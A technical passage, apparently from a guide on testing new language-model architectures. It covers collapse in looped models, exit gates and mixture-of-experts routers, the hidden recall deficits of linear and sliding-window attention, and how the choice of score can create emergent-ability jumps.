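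Stress runs can miss faults that depend on a particular format or program. FlashAttention's bias comes from exact ties and the spacing of bf16 numbers, so another format might not reproduce it. To find a mismatch like M1's, the developer can generate text with the inference program, score the same tokens with the training program, and compare the probabilities. The developer can run this check on the pretrained model before reinforcement learning begins, because it needs no training.

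## New components that the network learns not to use

Training sometimes leads a network to bypass a new component because that is the easiest way to lower the loss. The rest of the network is usually a working transformer, so the loss falls much as it would in an ordinary model. The result is effectively a smaller conventional model, and the resources spent on the new component are wasted.

Zhang and colleagues left the mixing matrices of constrained hyper-connections out of a model without raising its loss. This is a mild example of a network not using a new component, but a looped model can learn to bypass most of its computation.

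### Three runs of a looped model

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight transformer blocks. Two blocks turn the tokens into vectors e, four form the loop, and two produce the output. The loop starts from a random state s₀ and computes

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}),

where an adapter first combines e and the previous state into one vector per token. The number of loops varied at random during training, with a mean of 32. At 32 loops, the signal passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 blocks.

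Small test models with a width of 1,024 trained reliably on up to 10 billion tokens. All the normalisation schemes worked, and the initial weights made little difference. The large run that followed, with a width of 5,280, took three attempts.

In the first, the loss soon stopped improving. The correlation between the vectors of different tokens had risen to 1.0, so the model computed the same vector at every position. The researchers attribute this to the initialisation, with each loop mixing the tokens further. Attention outputs weighted averages, so repeated loops can shrink the differences between tokens, just as repeated mixing shrinks the differences between the streams of hyper-connections.

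The second attempt seemed to fix this. The correlation came close to 1 at the start, but the model recovered after 150 steps. However, when the researchers varied the number of loops on validation text, perplexity was the same with 1 loop as with 32. The model had learned to ignore the incoming state, so every loop computed the same function of e, and 132 blocks computed no more than eight would. The new adapter made this easier because it could learn to give the state a weight near zero, which is impossible with plain addition.

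| | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation in each block | Before each layer and after each addition | Before each layer only | As in the first run |
| Adapter | Adds e to the state | Learned matrix | Learned matrix |
| Embeddings multiplied by √width | No | Yes | Yes |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0004 | No change reported | 0.00004 or 0.0005 |
| Correlation between tokens | Rose to 1.0 | Near 1, then recovered | Never near 1 |
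| Effect of more loops | Loss had stalled | None | Lower perplexity |

The third run trained on about 800 billion tokens without notable loss spikes. Under the stricter scoring, the finished model solved 34.8% of the maths word problems in the GSM8K benchmark with 32 loops and none with one loop.

Settings that worked in small models failed in the large one, so the failure is related to scale, but the runs do not show which measure of scale or which setting was responsible. One candidate is the embedding multiplier, which equals 32 at the small width and about 73 at the large one, so leaving it out changes a wide model more. Geiping and colleagues did not test it separately, and they ran each large configuration only once. The paper also gives two learning rates for the third run. If the higher one is correct, a lower learning rate cannot explain why that run succeeded.

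The successful normalisation does not work in every looped model. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) tried it in a model that repeats 24 blocks four times. The loss stuck at about 7.4, compared with 2.03 for pre-norm, and almost all the gradient went to the last of the 24 blocks. Their model also receives the token embeddings only once, whereas the model of Geiping and colleagues receives e at every loop.

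In the same tests, plain post-norm trained successfully with one, two or three loops but failed to train with four. This is much clearer evidence of scale dependence, because only the number of loops changed.

### Exit-gate collapse

The model that Marchenko and colleagues trained has 1.4 billion parameters and an exit gate, a small learned component that gives each of the four loops a probability p_t of being the last. Every loop makes its own prediction, with loss L_t, and training minimises

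p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + p₄L₄ + β × KL(p, uniform).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it penalises exit probabilities that differ from 25% each.

Without the penalty, a small early difference between loops can reinforce itself. If the first loop predicts slightly better than the others, the gate gives it more weight, so the later loops receive less gradient and fall further behind. When p₁ reaches 1, the later loops receive no gradient, and the model trains as an ordinary transformer.

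For a gate that always exits after the first loop, the penalty is β × ln 4, which is 0.07 at β = 0.05 and 0.21 at β = 0.15. If the average loss of the four loops exceeds the first loop's loss by more than this penalty, always exiting after the first loop gives a lower total loss than exiting equally often after each of the four loops. Marchenko and colleagues tried four values of β with no learning-rate warm-up.

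| β | Highest p₁ after the first 50 steps | Later p₁ | Loss at step 2,000 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.38 | Still collapsed when the run ended at step 2,267 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 2.36 | Recovered by about step 1,000 |
| 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 2.39 | Recovered by about step 1,000 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 2.59 | Never collapsed |

The collapsed run's loss is between the losses of the two runs that recovered, so the loss curve does not show the collapse. However, the two recovered runs also spent much of their first 1,000 steps in or near collapse, which makes the three losses more alike. Each setting had one seed, and the collapsed run might have recovered later.

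After full training, the looped model scored 83.3 on GSM8K, while an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, trained on the same data, scored 69.1. A looped run that stayed collapsed would probably score about as low as the ordinary model, despite using about four times as much training compute.

A warm-up of 1,000 steps prevented the collapse at β = 0.15, and at β = 0.05 it let the gate recover by about step 1,500. With the warm-up and β = 0.15, the gate also stayed stable in a 1.86-billion-parameter model trained on 1.48 trillion tokens. These results link the collapse to the training settings. Marchenko and colleagues did not repeat the sweep at several model sizes, so nobody knows whether a larger model needs a higher β.

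A gate that survives pretraining can still collapse in reinforcement learning. In the larger model, the probability of using the last loop fell from 0.29 to 0.03 within about 106 steps, and the average reward later dropped from 0.69 to 0.23. Reinforcement learning lowers the probability of unsuccessful answers. Because the last loop gave the sampled words the highest probability, moving weight to earlier loops made those answers less likely without improving the model's answers. In a second run, the researchers blocked the reinforcement learning gradient from reaching the gate, and the probability of using the last loop stayed near 0.29. They also changed several other settings, so the comparison does not show whether blocking the gradient prevented the collapse.

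### Loops that add nothing or do harm

Exit probabilities can look healthy even when some loops barely affect the loss. In an eight-loop run by Marchenko and colleagues, the gate spread the exit probability evenly over loops four to eight, but loops five to eight each changed the loss by about 0.01 or less.

Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi (2026), in *LoopFormer*, found that looped models trained to allow early exits also had loops that did little. The simplest version, which repeats three blocks, had a perplexity of 12.61 after two loops, 11.66 after four and 11.60 after eight. The last four loops therefore used half the compute but lowered perplexity by only 0.06. The model's internal vectors barely changed from loop to loop. An ordinary transformer with six blocks reached 11.13 with a quarter of the compute of the eight-loop run, though it had twice as many blocks to store.

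The paper's proposed design gives each loop a signal of how far the computation has progressed and trains short sequences of loops to match the full sequence. Its perplexity fell from 14.30 after two loops to 11.12 after four and 10.28 after eight. The network therefore used the later loops, but its perplexity after two loops was worse than the simple version's.

Extra loops can also stop helping because the computation is finished. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) tested a 57-million-parameter model trained with an average of eight loops. Its loss fell from 3.80 with one loop to 3.20 with eight, then stayed level up to 32. The KL divergence between the predictions of successive loops was 0.39 at the second loop, 0.0005 at the eighth and 0.0000085 at the sixteenth. If the loops were idle, the divergence would be close to zero from the start.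 The measurement comes from a single seed.

Additional loops can even make predictions worse. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small models to follow chains of invented facts, where each answer leads to the next question. Adding loops at first increased the correct answer's margin over its closest rival, then reduced it. The margin declined more slowly in models trained with a varying number of loops.

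The initial weights strongly affected the results. With ordinary random weights and five loops in training, additional loops made no difference to one of five seeds, helped another solve longer chains, and helped the other three solve longer chains to varying degrees before making them worse. The pattern was more consistent when the output weights started at zero, so that each block initially left its input unchanged. Models with four, six and eight blocks showed no clear trend with size in how much longer than the training chains their solved chains could be. These results link the fault to initialisation and training, though the range of sizes is too narrow to rule out an effect of scale.

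*Inside the Loop* (2026) reports that moving a run to another type of processor, with the same seed, changed how long a chain some trained looped models could solve. In *Loopback Transformer* (2026), a 191-million-parameter looped design beat a plain looped model by 0.06 to 0.07 in loss on all three seeds. Against a standard transformer, the differences were −0.0047, +0.0011 and −0.0064, so the ranking reversed on one seed. Developers should therefore measure how much a model uses its loops on several seeds.

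### Routers that neglect most experts

In a mixture of experts, the router can bypass most of the experts. If it sends slightly more tokens to one expert at the start of training, that expert gets more gradient and improves faster than the others. The router then learns to send it even more tokens. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that the neglected experts get too little gradient to learn properly.

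The usual remedy adds a balancing loss to the training loss:

α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N).

N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router gives that expert. If each token goes to one of four experts and the router uses them evenly, every f_i and P_i is 0.25 and the expression equals α. If all tokens go to the first expert, with an average probability of 0.97, the expression equals 3.88α. The fractions come from counting tokens and have no gradient, so the loss works by lowering the router's probabilities for experts that receive many tokens.

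A large balancing-loss weight α can harm the model. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the balancing loss is meant both to prevent collapse and to give each processor the same amount of work. Modeling language well may require using some experts more than others, in which case strict balance works against the main training objective.

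Bias-based balancing avoids this extra gradient. It adds a bias b_i to each expert's router score before the selection and updates it after every batch:

b_i ← b_i + u × sign(average load − load of expert i).

The gap between a busy expert and a neglected one closes by 2u per step. A gap of 0.4 takes 2,000 steps to close with u = 0.0001, 200 with u = 0.001 and 20 with u = 0.01. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports that the lowest rate adapted slowly, while the highest made the biases fluctuate late in training and worsened the balance.

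Once a router is nearly certain of its choice, the balancing loss may no longer help, because the gradient through the softmax almost vanishes. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers* (2026) raised the loss coefficient from 0.01 to 0.08 in an image-generating model, but expert use in the stuck layers changed by less than 0.05%. A bias doesn't depend on this gradient, but it can take many steps to correct the imbalance. If the neglected expert trails by 9.2, which with two experts means a probability of about 0.0001, closing the gap at u = 0.001 takes about 4,600 steps.

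Small tests can hide the damage done when a mixture-of-experts router leaves some experts unused. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) describes an image classifier with two experts. With narrow experts, accuracy fell as the load became less even. Collapse onto one expert hardly affected accuracy when the experts were wide enough for one to do the whole task. An easy test task could also hide the damage in a language model, since one expert may be enough for it.

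Collapse also becomes harder to detect as the number of experts grows. If the router picks two experts per token, each expert receives an average of 1,024 tokens from a batch of 4,096 when there are 8 experts, and 64 when there are 128. Even with uniformly random routing, these counts would typically vary by about 3% with 8 experts and 12% with 128. An unused expert wastes an eighth of the layer's expert parameters when there are 8 experts but less than 1% when there are 128, so it is less likely to noticeably affect the loss.

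This arithmetic does not show that collapse becomes more likely. Testing whether it does requires changing only the number of experts. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) does this in a series of runs with 8 to 128 experts of fixed size, two of them active per token.

### Tests for an unused component

The most direct way to test whether a network uses a component is to remove it from the trained model. The developer can skip the later loops, replace a mixing matrix with the identity, or send tokens to random experts. If the loss stays the same, the network was not using the component. If the loss rises, the network depends on the component, but perhaps only because the other layers adapted to it during training. To find out whether the component improves the model, the developer has to train a second model without it, as Zhang and colleagues did.

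Freezing a new component at its random initial weights separates the benefit of its structure from the benefit of what it learns. For example, a developer can train one model with a frozen router and another with a trainable one. If both reach the same loss, learned routing has no measurable benefit at that model size.

For looped models and mixtures of experts, the developer can also vary the number of loops or of experts per token at inference. This test can mislead if the model always trained with the same number. Logan trained a small model with exactly four loops, and its loss was 1.97 with four loops, 6.01 with one and 2.50 with sixteen. The high loss with one loop shows only that the model had never trained that way. A fairer comparison for such a model is an ordinary transformer that applies the same blocks once.

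| Measurement | Sign of a fault | Other explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more loops | The same at every setting | If level only after several loops, the computation may be finished |
| Average correlation between the vectors of different tokens, after each loop | Close to 1 | A brief rise at the start of training |
| KL divergence between the predictions of successive loops | Close to zero from the second loop | Very easy text |
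| Exit probability of each loop | Almost all on the first | An early collapse that recovers |
| Share of tokens sent to each expert, in each layer | Many experts near zero | Test text on a narrow range of subjects |

The measurements in the table need only a few batches of text, so a developer can take them every few hundred steps at the start of a run, then at each checkpoint, and again during reinforcement learning. A later section covers router entropy as a warning signal and DeepSeek's Anticipatory Routing.

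Passing these tests on a small model is not enough, because Geiping and colleagues' small models trained reliably too. The developer should repeat the tests on a short run with the planned width, number of loops and number of experts. In Marchenko and colleagues' runs, the gate collapsed within a few hundred steps of a 100,000-step pretraining schedule, so a 1,000-step trial would have revealed the collapse using 1% of the pretraining compute.

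## Abilities that loss and standard benchmarks fail to show as missing

The loss curve does not show that a model lacks an ability, so the developer finds out only by running a test that requires it. MiniMax did not notice such a failure in its hybrid models until it had trained a large one.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, used full attention in one layer out of eight and Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, in the rest. In MiniMax's tests during development, small hybrids did just as well as full-attention models on MMLU, the reasoning test BBH, the mathematics test MATH and the long-document test LongBench. At a larger scale, the hybrids had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts, such as who wrote a certain novel and in which country that person was born.

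MiniMax then developed proxy metrics, tests that need less compute and are meant to track this weakness, and revised the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. The team still did not know whether the proxies would predict real performance in even larger models. Repeatedly revising a model against a proxy also makes the proxy less informative, because some changes raise the score without restoring the ability. A developer can guard against this by keeping a second multi-hop test, with different subject matter and format, out of the tuning.

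M2 used full attention in every layer. MiniMax (2025) explained the decision in a post of 30 October, but gave no scores for the multi-hop deficits and did not say at what model sizes they appeared. Besides quality, the reasons it gave included immature software for linear attention and linear attention's far greater sensitivity to numerical precision.

### The sliding-window test

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives figures for a different hybrid. The developers took models at M2's scale, replaced part of their full attention with sliding-window attention, and continued pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens.

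| Test after pretraining | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Extracting the most common words, 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| The same, 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Several lookups in one text, 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| The same, 128,000 tokens | 99 | 93 |
| Translating from Kalamang with a grammar book in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
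| Translating into Kalamang | 44.8 | 27.2 |

A developer who looked only at MMLU and MATH would have seen no difference between the designs. The ties at 32,000 tokens are limited evidence that the designs perform equally well, because a score of 99 leaves almost no room for one to do better.

After fine-tuning, the sliding-window model scored lower on the programming test SWE-bench Verified (50.2 against 54.7) and on a telecom customer-service test (21.0 against 32.5), but higher on the retail version of the same test (67.5 against 62.3). *The MiniMax-M2 Series* attributes the lower scores to tasks longer than 32,000 tokens. Some of the differences are too small to interpret, such as the scores of 53.4 and 51.5 on a set of 103 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which differ by two questions.

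The conversion may also have made sliding windows look worse than they are. MiniMax found that the heads that retrieve distant information, including induction heads, formed early in pretraining and hardly changed during continued training. Restricting such a head to a sliding window prevents it from attending to the distant text it relies on. A model trained with windows from the start could form these heads in its full-attention layers instead.

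### Separating model size from context length

The sliding-window comparison keeps model size fixed while context length grows, so the widening gap on the word-extraction task is an effect of length. Because the comparison includes no small models, it does not measure the effect of size.

The multi-hop deficits appeared when MiniMax moved to larger models, but size may not have caused them. If small models of both designs cannot combine facts at all, both score near chance, and the test cannot show a difference between them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu found that models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, scored no better than chance on the simplest two-hop questions, even in texts of about 100 tokens. The hybrid may therefore have had the same weakness at every size, even if tests could detect it only in the larger models.

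To separate the two explanations, a developer can train both designs at two sizes and test each model at two context lengths, on a task that even the small baseline can learn. If the gap between the designs grows with context length at both sizes, context length is probably the cause, whereas a gap that grows with model size at a fixed length is probably due to size.

### What a fixed-size state can hold

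Full attention keeps a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows with the text. The simplest form of linear attention adds everything into one matrix:

S = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_n k_nᵀ.

A query q then returns

Sq = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … + v_n(k_n·q).

If the keys are perpendicular and have length 1, the query k₃ returns exactly v₃, because its dot product with every other key is zero. But at most 128 keys of dimension 128 can be perpendicular to one another. Any further key is a weighted sum of those 128, so under any update rule, querying the matrix with it returns the same weighted sum of their values, even if the text paired that key with a different value.

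If the keys point in random directions, recall degrades before the number of stored pairs reaches 128. With n pairs stored, the unwanted values add up to noise about √((n − 1)/128) times the size of the wanted value, which is 0.28 for 11 pairs, 1 for 129 pairs and 2.8 for 1,001 pairs. Erasing an old value before writing a new one, as Gated DeltaNet does, reduces the noise but does not raise the limit of 128.

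A network can still pick the right answer from a noisy result if it only has to choose among known candidates, but the number of bits in its state limits how much it can store. If a text assigns one of 65,536 possible values to each of n names, recording the assignment takes 16n bits. If the state has fewer bits, two texts with different assignments must leave the network in the same state, and it will answer a question about at least one of them wrongly. A 128 × 128 matrix of 16-bit numbers has 262,144 bits, so it can hold at most 16,384 name-value pairs.

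A model with 30 such layers of 16 heads each would have 480 of these matrices and a limit of about 7.9 million pairs, which is more than fit into a million tokens. A lack of bits alone therefore probably doesn't explain why a large model fails at 128,000 tokens. The practical limit is much lower, because the network must select what to store before the question arrives, and its reads and writes interfere with one another. Allen-Zhu likewise attributes the shallow reasoning of two recurrent designs to accumulated compression and retrieval errors rather than to memory capacity.

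Such errors matter most when an answer depends on a chain of lookups. If each lookup succeeds 99.5% of the time in one model and 95% in another, a test of single lookups shows a gap of 4.5 points. When an answer needs eight correct lookups in a row, the success rates are 96% and 66%. This would explain why a hybrid could match full attention on ordinary benchmarks and still fall behind on multi-hop reasoning, although MiniMax has not published the measurements needed to confirm it.

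Researchers had documented the recall problem before MiniMax encountered it. *Zoology* (Arora et al., 2023) compared attention with gated convolutions, another substitute that takes less compute, and traced 82% of the difference in perplexity to recalling information from earlier in the text. An attention model with 70 million parameters was better at this recall than a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, while a model with a fixed-size state cannot copy strings that contain more information than the state can hold. Neither result rules out hybrids, whose remaining full-attention layers can look up any token exactly.

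### Sparse attention in M3

MiniMax stopped using full attention again within eight months. M3, released in June 2026, uses sparse attention, which keeps every key and value but lets each query read only some of them. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a small scoring component divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and selects 16 blocks for each query and each group of heads, always including the query's own block. Each group therefore attends to at most 2,048 tokens for each query, less than 2% of a 128,000-token input.

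Lai and colleagues compared this design with full attention in a mixture-of-experts model with 109 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens. The loss curves were almost identical. On RULER, a set of long-input tests, the sparse model trained from scratch scored 77.5 at 32,000 tokens, against 75.0 for the full-attention model. A second sparse model, converted from full attention late in training and then trained on long inputs, scored 72.1 at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention. It was 1.4 points worse at word extraction and 2.2 points better at retrieval among distractors, but these differences could be noise. Lai and colleagues still list a remaining gap in long-context retrieval as a problem to solve.

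Their smaller experiments show how a design can lose retrieval ability while still doing well on the usual tests. In a pilot model with 10 billion parameters, they trained the scoring component only through the next-token loss. The model kept its ability on short texts but retrieved poorly from long ones, because this loss put little direct pressure on the component to choose relevant blocks. They therefore added a second loss that trains the component's scores to match the main attention weights. They also tried a sliding window that let each query read as many tokens as the sparse design. The sliding window had higher perplexity than the sparse design on tasks for AI agents, so how a design chooses its tokens matters as well as how many it reads.

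*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that M3 has about 428 billion parameters and uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. MiniMax claims that sparse attention matched full attention on "the vast majority of capabilities" in its experiments and that M3 accepts a million tokens. However, the scores above come from a model a quarter of M3's size, tested on inputs no longer than 128,000 tokens. MiniMax says M4 uses a revised version of the design in all 68 attention layers.

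### Hybrids that match full attention

Other developers have reported good results with linear attention. Moonshot AI published Kimi Linear in October 2025, the same month as MiniMax's post. The model has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and uses three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. Moonshot trained it and a full-attention version on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, and Kimi Linear scored higher overall on short and long inputs, including RULER at 128,000 tokens. Merrill and colleagues' comparison of a 7-billion-parameter hybrid with the closely matched Olmo 3 is further evidence in favor of such hybrids.

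Two other hybrids are larger in total size but provide less evidence about attention, because the models they were compared with also differed in data, training recipe or other parts of the architecture. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and the same ratio of layer types as Kimi Linear. The company reported that the base model beat Alibaba's dense 32-billion-parameter model on most benchmarks. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H has up to 56 billion parameters and uses attention in about 8% of its layers. It roughly matched Llama and Qwen transformers of similar size on standard benchmarks.

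Kimi Linear is the strongest counterexample to the view that linear attention must reduce quality. Its success does not contradict MiniMax's findings, because it had twice MiniMax-Text-01's share of full-attention layers and a newer linear layer that can erase old values. It also had about 3 billion active parameters, compared with MiniMax-Text-01's 46 billion, so tests at its size would have missed any multi-hop deficit that becomes visible only in much larger models.

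### Whether equal loss means equal ability

Developers could skip most ability tests if the loss determined what a model can do. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025) provides evidence for something close to this. It plots models' training or validation loss against their loss on benchmark tasks. Models trained on the same data fell near one curve, and changing the data moved the curve. Model size, context length, optimiser settings and even the choice between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a recurrent design, had little effect on it.

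In the 1.2-billion-parameter comparison by Zhao and colleagues, on the other hand, loss was a poor guide to accuracy for two changes to attention.

| Design | Validation loss | Increase over baseline | Average accuracy on 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.489 | | 0.483 |
| Sigmoid attention | 2.547 | 2.4% | 0.322 |
| SSMax | 2.563 | 3.0% | 0.421 |
| Attention residuals | 2.817 | 13% | 0.422 |

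SSMax and attention residuals reached nearly the same accuracy with very different losses. Sigmoid attention had a lower loss than either but by far the worst accuracy. Attention residuals raised loss by 0.33 and lowered accuracy by 6 points. At that rate, sigmoid attention's 0.06 increase in loss would have lowered accuracy by about 1 point, but accuracy fell by 16 points.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss of sharp attention. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the sigmoid model's accuracy fell from 0.42 to almost zero. The last word often depends on one detail earlier in the passage, and the sigmoid model spread its attention too widely to pick out that detail. Softpick, which can still concentrate on one token, did well.

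The formula they used supports part of this explanation. Their sigmoid attention gives a token with score x the weight

σ(x + b)/n,

where b is learned and n is the sequence length. No weight can exceed 1/n. With 1,024 tokens, a head that singles out one of them passes on less than a thousandth of its value, whereas softmax can pass on nearly all of it. The inventors of this form of sigmoid attention correct for length inside the sigmoid, by setting b to about −log n, so a single token can still receive a weight near 1. The failure may therefore belong to the altered formula more than to sigmoid attention in general.

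The accuracy figures also need checking. Zhao and colleagues write that accuracy fell by between 0.03 and 0.08 on each of the 11 tasks other than LAMBADA. With LAMBADA included, the average drop is at most 0.11, not 0.16. The drops they describe for SSMax, 0.014 to 0.025 on nearly every task, are also inconsistent with an average of 0.06. Random guessing would average roughly 0.31 across the 12 tasks, so the sigmoid model's average of 0.322 is barely above chance, which is hard to reconcile with its loss.

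Prompt length might explain this. Both failing formulas contain n, and all the training sequences had 1,024 tokens. If the code sets n to the input length, a 100-token question makes every sigmoid weight about ten times larger than it was at the same position in training. SSMax multiplies its scores by log n, which falls only from 6.9 to 4.6. This milder change would fit its smaller loss of accuracy. Validation on full-length sequences would not reveal the problem. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it could be tested by repeating the benchmarks on the trained models with n fixed at 1,024.

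Even if the figures hold, both studies can be right. *LLMs on the Line* relates one loss to another, while Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy, which changes only when a wrong answer scores higher than the right one. Two designs with the same average loss have the same abilities only if they also make their errors in the same places. That is more plausible when both designs are established than when one of them can no longer look up an individual token.

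To test whether loss hides missing abilities in a particular new design, a developer can train it and the baseline on the same data at several sizes, save checkpoints, and plot accuracy on each task against validation loss. If the new design's points fall on the baseline's curve for every task, the loss is a fair guide within that range. If they fall below the curve only on tasks that require lookups, the new design lacks an ability that the average loss doesn't show. It also helps to record the loss separately for tokens that the model could predict by recalling an earlier pair.

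### Synthetic tests

Real text mixes many abilities, and small models trained on it get noisy scores. Allen-Zhu found that for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, accuracy varied by 2 to 4 points between random seeds, while architectures differed by 1 to 2 points. In synthetic tests, researchers avoid much of this noise by training small models on invented data that requires one ability.

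Associative recall is the simplest such test. The model reads pairs such as "F 4, K 9, B 2" and then has to complete "K" with 9. The developer can raise the number of pairs until the model fails, and repeat this for different state sizes.

Allen-Zhu considers associative recall too shallow to compare architectures, because small models with few layers solve it easily. He chose tasks that need several steps inside the network, without written reasoning, in inputs of about 4,000 tokens or fewer, and that resemble skills useful in practice. There are five:

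- Depo tests reasoning depth. The model reads links such as B→A, D→C, A→D and C→B in random order and has to name, say, the second successor of B, which is D. The hardest versions ask for 8 or 16 steps.
- Brevo tests breadth. The model has to list everything that an item depends on, directly or indirectly, in a valid order.
- Capo measures how many bits of fact a model stores per parameter, using invented biographies that it sees only 100 times each.
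- Mano tests arithmetic with facts the model has memorised, modulo 23.
- Lano tests whether the model can work out the structure of sequences generated by an ambiguous grammar.

In these tests, full transformers reasoned about twice as deeply as the recurrent designs. Synthetic tests also helped trace Mamba2's advantage over gated linear attention to a small convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens. Without the convolution, Mamba2 fell to the level of gated linear attention. When Allen-Zhu added similar convolution layers to gated linear attention, its reasoning depth rose from one step to four. A developer who compared only the original designs might have attributed the advantage to Mamba2's way of updating its state.

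The argument against testing associative recall is sound for designs that keep every key and value. But a design with a fixed-size state cannot keep them all, and recall over a large enough number of pairs tests that limit. Allen-Zhu also avoids long inputs, partly because results on inputs longer than those in training vary between seeds. His tasks would therefore probably have missed MiniMax's sliding-window fault, which showed clearly only beyond 32,000 tokens.

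### Choosing a test from what the design gives up

The developer can use the equations to identify an operation that the baseline can perform but the new design cannot, or can perform only less exactly. The test should require that operation and get harder as the measure of scale that makes the operation difficult for the new design increases.

| What the design gives up | Test | What to increase |
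|---|---|---|
| A separate memory for each token (linear attention) | Recall of many pairs, or copying random strings | Number of pairs, or length of the string |
| Direct access to distant tokens (sliding windows) | Lookup of a fact placed inside and outside the window | Distance to the fact |
| Reading the whole text at once (block selection) | Counting words, or combining facts from separate blocks | Number of blocks needed |
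| Weights that sum to one (sigmoid attention) | Lookup of a single token | Input length, including lengths shorter than in training |
| Exact retrieval at every step (any of these) | Chains of links, as in Depo | Number of steps |

The obvious way to test M3's design is to vary how many blocks contain the facts a question needs. Each group of heads can choose 15 blocks besides the query's own, so a question that needs facts from 10 blocks barely tests the design, while one that needs 100 forces the network to gather them over several layers or several generated tokens. Word extraction depends on the whole text, and both the sliding-window model and the sparse model lost points on it at 128,000 tokens, though the sparse model lost very few.

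The baseline should score well above chance and below about 95%, so that the new architecture has room to score higher or lower. A test aimed at the missing ability also needs fewer questions, because the gap is larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2 points around an accuracy of 50%, a developer needs about 10,000 independent questions per model. Detecting a gap of 18 points around an accuracy of 80% takes fewer than 100.

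A model trained only on the synthetic task shows what the design can learn under ideal conditions. The developer should also test checkpoints pretrained on real text with the same questions, because a network that can store 1,000 pairs may not learn to do so from ordinary documents. For a fixed-size state, the developer can plot the largest number of pairs each model recalls with 90% accuracy against the size of its state. If that number doubles whenever the state doubles, the developer can use the curve to estimate roughly how many pairs the full-size model will recall, and compare this with the number of facts in its longest inputs.

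## Abilities and behaviours that change abruptly with size

Extrapolating a recall curve to full-size models, as in the last test of the previous section, works only if the ability improves steadily with size. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Models below a certain size score no better than chance, while larger ones do well. A developer who tests a new design only on small models would then have no trend to extrapolate.

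Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They collected dozens of examples, all from transformers. On an arithmetic test with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, as did Google's LaMDA models with fewer than 68 billion. The size at which an ability appears can therefore vary even within one architecture, and Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may lower it.

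Researchers comparing architectures can mistake a failure caused by a model's small size for a limit of its design. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or its training on next-token prediction might be the cause. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute, later scored above chance without the changes they had proposed.

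### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of score produces most of these jumps. Small error rates compound, as they do in the chains of lookups in the previous section. If errors are independent and each token is right with probability p, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability p^L. The table shows this probability for 20 tokens.

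| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the exact-match score rises from almost zero to two thirds. A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 has a 31% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

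Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication with the GPT-3 family. The jump disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. They also found that over 92% of the abilities other researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under one of two scores. One was exact match, and the other was a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability.

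The formula is an approximation because errors in an answer are not really independent. With a per-token accuracy of 0.95, 95% of answers would be entirely right if all the errors fell in the remaining 5%, but none would be if every answer contained one error. Two designs with the same per-token accuracy can therefore have very different exact-match scores, so a developer should record both measures.

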